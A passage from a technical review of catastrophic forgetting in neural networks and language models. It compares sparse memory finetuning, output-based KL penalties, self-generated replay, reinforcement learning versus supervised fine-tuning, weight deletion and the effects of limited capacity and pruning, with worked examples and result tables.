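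Experiments that don't use invented biographies give less exact evidence. *SelfAug* (2025) reports that fine-tuning badly damaged instruction-following but hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge. This fits the idea that models mostly lose access to what they have learned, but multiple-choice tests can understate losses, as they did for pruned models.

A fact that a model stores but cannot retrieve is as useless to the user as one that has been erased. The remedies differ, because a few examples may restore access to a stored fact, while an erased fact has to come from the old weights or the old data.

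### Training only a few weights from the start

A method can also train only a small set of weights from the start, instead of cancelling changes afterwards. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million trainable memory slots replaced one feed-forward layer. For each token, four heads look up 32 slots each, and fine-tuning trains only the slots specific to the new material.

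To find them, the method compares the current batch of text with 1,000 batches of general web text:

score = share of the batch's look-ups × log(1,001 / (web batches that use the slot + 1))

A slot that gets 1% of the look-ups but appears in every web batch scores 0.01 × log(1) = 0. A slot that gets 0.2% of the look-ups and appears in nine web batches scores 0.002 × log(100.1), or about 0.009. The method trains the second slot and leaves the first unchanged, because general language depends on it.

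Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts one after another and trained 500 slots at each step. On a different set of factual questions, the score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which had learned at least as many of the new facts. This was partly due to the choice of slots, as the model forgot more when they trained all the slots that the text used, or the 500 most used without regard to the web text. The sparse method had a different optimiser in the main comparison, but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

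This model had memory slots from the start of pretraining. Results are more modest when researchers add slots to a model that is already trained. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added them to a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model gained 2.5 points on medical exam questions and stayed within about a point of its original results on two tests of forgetting. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned more and forgot more, so the sparse method may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting in models with added slots, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on school mathematics.

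There are cruder ways to limit training to some of the weights in an ordinary model. Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers, where they had found most of the early disruption. After training on the new people, the model's accuracy on the original questions was 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning and at most 22% for the other methods they tried, which included penalties and model merging.

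*A Deafening Silence* traces much of the forgetting in its experiments to words that the new text never uses. At every position in the text, training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens slightly. A Korean text rarely contains English words as right answers, so their scores only ever go down. Each push is tiny, but the Adam optimiser divides the average gradient by its usual size:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (usual gradient size + ε)

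The constant ε is normally 0.00000001. A steady gradient of 0.0000001 therefore gives 91% of a full step, almost as much as a gradient a thousand times larger. Raising ε to 0.0001, only for the table that scores the tokens, cuts the smaller gradient's step to 0.1% of full size, while a gradient of 0.001 still gives 91%. In effect, training then changes only the rows of the table that get large enough gradients from the new text. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The exception was a small model that had broken down completely at its high learning rate.

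In the same experiments, editing the affected rows after fine-tuning reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

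## Penalising changes in a language model's outputs

Weight penalties and pruned updates limit how far a model's weights move from their old values. Another approach lets the weights change freely and penalises changes in the model's outputs. Users see only the outputs, and many weight changes don't affect the outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can penalise these harmless changes, while a penalty on outputs allows them. However, engineers have to choose the inputs on which to compare old and new outputs, and the penalty doesn't directly limit changes on other inputs.

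### Recording the old network's answers

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied this idea to image classifiers whose original training images were no longer available. Their method compares the outputs on the new task's images:

1. Run the old network on every new image and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories.
2. Add output units for the new categories and train only these at first.
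3. Train the whole network to give the correct new labels and, on the same images, the recorded old probabilities.

Suppose the old network recognises scenes and the new task is to name bird species. Given a photograph of a sparrow, the old network might assign a probability of 0.6 to "forest" and 0.3 to "garden". These probabilities need not be correct, because they only record how the network responded before it was trained on the new task.

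The table gives percentage accuracy for three pairs of tasks. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs. In the first row the old weights never change, so its old-task figures are the original accuracy.

| | Places365, after birds | Birds | ImageNet, after indoor scenes | Indoor scenes | ImageNet, after digits | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new output layers | 51.7 | 22.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 | 57.1 | 98.5 |
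| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 35.8 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 99.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 47.9 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 99.3 |
| Training on old and new data | 50.2 | 36.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 57.0 | 99.3 |

The penalty removed more than half of the forgetting in the first two pairs but only about a quarter in the third. Handwritten digits look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so matching the old outputs on digits does little to preserve them on photographs. In a larger network, VGG-16, learning the birds lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8.2 points with the penalty and 18.1 without it.

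The penalty also improved generalisation slightly. In four of seven task pairs, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on unseen images of the new task, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On two of the pairs, Li and Hoiem also tried penalising every weight equally for moving from its old value, and the output penalty gave a better combination of accuracy on the old and new tasks.

### Measuring the change in a prediction

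At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The usual measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

Suppose three words can come next. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then

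0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085

The divergence is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It equals the new model's average extra loss, compared with the old model, when predicting text the old model generated. A divergence of 0.085 nats at every position would make the new model's perplexity on that text about 9% higher than the old model's.

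The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in this example changes it only slightly, to 0.092, but the gap grows when the new model makes an old answer very unlikely. If a word's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, that word adds 0.46 to the divergence in the original order and almost nothing in the reverse order. The original order, called forward KL, is therefore better for detecting lost answers.

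EWC's penalty approximates this divergence, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain for language models in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. At the old weights, the divergence and its slope are both zero, so its Taylor expansion starts with the curvature term. The curvature equals the Fisher information F, so for a small change d in each weight, the divergence is about the sum of ½·F·d² over the weights, which is EWC's penalty.

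The approximation can fail badly for larger changes. In the one-weight classifier with p = 0.99, F is 0.0099. Lowering the weight by 6 gives an estimated divergence of ½ × 0.0099 × 6² = 0.18. But the probability of the correct label falls to 0.20, and the true divergence is 1.55, nearly nine times the estimate. This is consistent with what Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected, that EWC is overconfident that some weights are unimportant.

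### Text that the model generates itself

Developers rarely release their pretraining text, so outsiders cannot compare old and new outputs on it. Marek and colleagues use the model itself as a source of similar text. They freeze a copy of it before fine-tuning, give the copy only a marker for the start of a document, and let it generate the rest. Fine-tuning then minimises

L_new + λ × L_replay

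L_new is the ordinary next-token loss on the new text. L_replay is the KL divergence between the frozen copy and the model being trained, measured on the generated text.

They also tried the ordinary next-token loss as L_replay. On text generated by the old model, this loss has the same gradient on average as the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of ln(old probability) − ln(new probability) over such text, and only −ln(new probability), the next-token loss, depends on the weights being trained. The KL version is less noisy because it compares all the probabilities at each position, while the next-token loss uses only the probability of the token that the old model generated.

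In the first test, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but did not fall when the training data included generated examples of those tasks.

The next test was the mathematics experiment in which LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning taught the 205-million-weight model mathematics but made it worse at predicting its pretraining text. The KL penalty, with λ = 10, gave the least forgetting of any method tested. Generated text worked as well as real pretraining text, and the next-token loss did only slightly worse.

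Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model's pretraining text is not public. The model had been trained for conversation, but it still generated documents like those used in pretraining when given only the start marker. One sample began with the title of a medical trial, another with an account of the origins of Cinderella, and a third with a Python program. With the KL penalty applied to such text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all its accuracy on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions.

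### The same text with two different targets

The Llama experiment also used substitute text from the pretraining collection of OLMo 3, a different model. The KL penalty worked equally well on this text, but ordinary next-token training on it caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay.

The likely reason is that the next-token loss trains the model to match the word frequencies in the substitute text, while the KL penalty trains it to match the old model's probabilities. Suppose the old Llama model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but in the substitute text they follow 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The next-token loss pushes the first word's probability from 70% towards 40%, whereas the KL penalty keeps it at 70%. The KL penalty uses the text only to determine where to compare the two models, so the text doesn't become more new material to learn,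 as it does with the next-token loss.

Marek and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately. Other substitute text has worked better. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) added ordinary training on public web text to the fine-tuning of four Qwen models, which greatly reduced forgetting. Substitute text probably helps when it is closer than the new task to the model's original training data, and does harm when it adds another large shift.

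Riemer and colleagues used LoRA to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each model learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or making up a headline, from 1,000 examples. They measured forgetting as the average fall on six tests of general ability, and learning as the gain in a score for how closely the model's answers resemble the reference answers. This similarity score was about 81 before training. Their KL penalty uses the new task's data and compares the original and trained models in the reverse order. The table gives averages over the four models, in points.

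| KL penalty strength | Forgetting, no replay | Learning, no replay | Forgetting, with replay | Learning, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning. Stronger penalties prevented almost all forgetting, but at a strength of 0.1 the models also learned very little. Combining the weakest penalty with replay, which in this table means one passage of web text for each new example, cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8. Using three or seven passages helped only slightly more.

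Two of their findings disagree with those of Marek and colleagues. They tried text generated by the models themselves but could not make it varied enough to help. They may have prompted the models differently, which could matter a great deal, but they do not describe how they did it. They also found that larger models forgot more. Without protection, the smallest model lost 9.3 points and the largest lost 20.9, so the 14-billion-weight model ended slightly below where the 1.5-billion-weight model had started. They trained all four models at a learning rate chosen for the 3-billion-weight one, which may have been too high for the larger ones.

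The older form of replay stores real examples from earlier tasks, and its benefits can be small. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on general instructions, school mathematics and competition mathematics in turn. Replaying old examples at fixed intervals raised the final average score by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Choosing the examples the model seemed most likely to forget, and gradually spacing out the repetitions, raised it by 1.9 to 2.4 points. This average reflects both how well the models retained old tasks and how well they learned the latest one, so it does not show how much forgetting either schedule prevented.

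### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Some training methods keep a model's outputs close to the old ones without a penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*.

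They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. Because the training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with hardly any change in the models' old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains but substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

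To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a small experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, then trained it further on the digits only. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then tested how well different measures of change predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction.

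| Change between the old and new network | Share of the variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Internal signals | 0.52–0.55 |
| Absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

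The fourth row uses essentially the same quantity as EWC's penalty, with Fisher information from the old task. It predicts forgetting much less well than the change in outputs does. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this lower figure to noise in their estimates.

An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old model. Suppose that any even label counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and that the old network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.2 and the odd labels 0.4 in total. The new network can be right every time by dropping the odd labels and rescaling the others to 0.67 and 0.33, or by always answering "8". The reverse KL divergence from the old network is 0.51 for the first solution and 1.61 for the second. Reinforcement learning leads towards the first solution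 because it raises the probability of correct answers that the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning leads to the second if the supplied labels are all "8".

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the perfect solution closest to the original model. Their proof concerns reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting better. The difference is probably minor here, since both predicted it well.

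They also tested whether staying close to the original outputs matters more than the training method. They worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the network's outputs least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, supervised training on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled as it learned, gave results similar to full reinforcement learning.

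Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The source of the training answers mattered more. Supervised training on answers the model had generated before fine-tuning still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

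This is consistent with the finding by Riemer and colleagues that a KL penalty on new data prevented most forgetting. They used supervised fine-tuning, which can change a model's outputs a lot. Reinforcement learning already keeps the outputs fairly close to the original model's, so a penalty has less forgetting to prevent.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting in a Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

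### Distance on new data and distance on old data

Shenfeld and colleagues measure the KL divergence on the new task, while Marek and colleagues penalise it on text that resembles the old data. A model's outputs on new questions could stay close to what they were before training on the new task, even as its answers to old questions change. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they cannot yet explain why a change on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

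Luo and colleagues argue that only the divergence on old data limits forgetting directly. They prove that

fall in the old task's score ≤ B × √(H/2 × KL)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on old questions and the old model's answers. For a one-token answer scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.085 allows a fall of at most 21 percentage points. For a 100-token answer, the same divergence gives a limit of 206 points, which is no limit at all. Guaranteeing a fall of at most 10 points would require a divergence of only 0.0002 nats per token. The formula is a good reason to measure change on old data, but it cannot predict how much a model will forget.

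The test trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on five recent sets of questions about images, one set after another. The images ranged from medical illustrations to financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are two common forms of reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Average just after learning each task | Average after the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
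| GRPO with a KL penalty on new data | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning again forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it still lost 11 to 14 points. The KL penalty on new data improved the final average for this model by 3.7 points. Luo and colleagues report that the penalty did not improve the average consistently across the three model sizes they tested, and that it always reduced learning.

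CPO, the paper's own method, penalises changes in weights rather than outputs because it keeps no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises the absolute size of any later change to them. Protecting the same number of random weights gave a final average of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. CPO also kept the KL divergence on earlier tasks much lower than GSPO did. A well-chosen weight penalty can therefore preserve a model's outputs without measuring them during training.

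### Learning a task by deleting weights

Pruning can also teach a model something new while changing its outputs very little. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, gave each weight in one part of every feed-forward layer a trainable score. At the end of training, they set the weights with negative scores to zero and left the rest at their pretrained values. The method deleted fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights.

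Deleting weights through reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. In a model with 1 billion weights, deletion reached 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning. Across three model sizes, deletion kept the forward KL divergence on the new task at or below 0.05 and the average score on six tests of old abilities within a point of its original value. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower on those tests, and LoRA and training randomly chosen weights lost up to 5.4 points.

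Restricting training to a few weights does not fully explain the new method's lower KL divergence and forgetting. Training a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as the new method deleted, gave higher values for both. The results broadly fit the link between KL divergence and forgetting, though not exactly. Full fine-tuning of the largest model reached a divergence of 1.5 and lost at most 3.1 points, while another method lost 5.4 points with a divergence of 1.3 or less.

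These models had nearly all their weights left, so the result does not show that a heavily pruned model would also learn without forgetting.

### Models with no room left

An output penalty can prevent forgetting only if some setting of the weights works for both old and new data. Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuning them on Spanish with a KL penalty on English text.

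A model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight (120 million in total) learned Spanish without getting worse at English. For a model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight (about 100 billion in total), any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and λ only determined the balance between the two.

The suggested cause is limited capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. The lower figure comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measured how much factual knowledge models could store when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

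At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with 6 million weights would hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 MB. Training on 120 million tokens would fill that capacity if the model stored 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. With 100 billion tokens, 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits per token would be enough.

The comparison between these two models is not quite fair, because the one with less training also had less English to lose. In another test, Marek and colleagues removed this difference by pretraining models of several sizes until they predicted English equally well, then fine-tuning them to the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. With a strong penalty, some of the small or heavily trained models did not reach the target loss in Spanish within 100 passes through the data.

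Loss of plasticity might also explain why heavily trained models struggle. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models with 5 to 314 million weights became worse at learning Vietnamese after long training on other languages. The decline came later in larger models but still happened. In Marek and colleagues' experiment, however, every model reached the target in Spanish when the penalty was weak, although this caused severe forgetting. Since those models could still learn, a conflict between old and new knowledge better explains their difficulty.

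Marek and colleagues did not measure the stored information itself, and most of their models had fewer than 50 million weights. But the problem could affect models in use. Developers often train small models for much longer than is efficient, because they are cheaper to run. Some developers have used up to 60,000 training tokens per weight.

### Pruning before further training

Pruning should make a shortage of capacity worse if the removed weights stay at zero. For example, a hypothetical model with 1 billion weights that can each store 2 bits has room for 2 billion bits. If its old knowledge takes up 1.2 billion bits and a new task needs another 0.3 billion, both fit. Pruning more than a quarter of the weights would leave too little room for both, assuming that it does not change how much each remaining weight can store.

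| Sparsity | Capacity, billion bits | Old knowledge lost through pruning | Effect of the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | None | Fits in the free space |
| 30% | 1.4 | None | Displaces 0.1 billion bits of old knowledge |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 billion bits | Displaces another 0.3 billion bits |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 billion bits | Does not fit, even if the model forgets everything else |

At 30% sparsity, the model in this example looks undamaged until the new training begins. The pruning removed capacity that the model needed to learn the new task, but an engineer who tested it only before that training would conclude that the missing weights had been superfluous.

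In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) pruned a language model during pretraining and then fine-tuned it on other tasks. Removing 30% to 40% of the weights affected neither its pretraining loss nor its results on the new tasks. Medium levels of pruning raised the pretraining loss and prevented useful knowledge from transferring to the new tasks. High levels also prevented the model from fitting the new tasks' training data.

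Gordon and colleagues measured how well pruned models learned new tasks, but not how much of their old ability remained afterwards. No other experiment described here compares forgetting in pruned and dense language models that have learned the same new material equally well. The claim that pruning before further training increases forgetting is therefore an inference from the results on capacity.

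The assumption that every remaining weight stores the same amount of information is also doubtful. *No Free Prune* (2024) measured how much noisy data small sparse networks could memorise. At the same sparsity, the amount depended on the pruning method, and networks memorised more when their masks were chosen using the training data. A mask can carry information in the positions of its zeros. At 50% sparsity, it can hold up to 1 bit per original weight, or 2 bits per remaining weight.

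Penalising changes in outputs may help a pruned model keep old knowledge, but it should help little with learning new knowledge. The pruning mask reflects the old data, and if it stays fixed, new training can store information only in the remaining weights. PackNet avoids this problem by reusing the removed weights for the new task.

Even if the inference is correct, a comparison could easily miss the effect. Pruning often removes many facts from a language model before the new training starts, so the model cannot forget them during that training. The pruned model may therefore show less forgetting than a dense model even though it ends up with less of the original knowledge. A fair comparison has to include the facts lost to pruning as well.

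A KL penalty would not create free capacity, and in a model without any, a strong penalty would prevent the new learning, as it did in the small models trained on Spanish. If the penalty compared outputs with those of the pruned model, it would also preserve that model's errors. Using the original dense model as the reference could help to restore lost abilities, but this would compete with the new task for the same weights.
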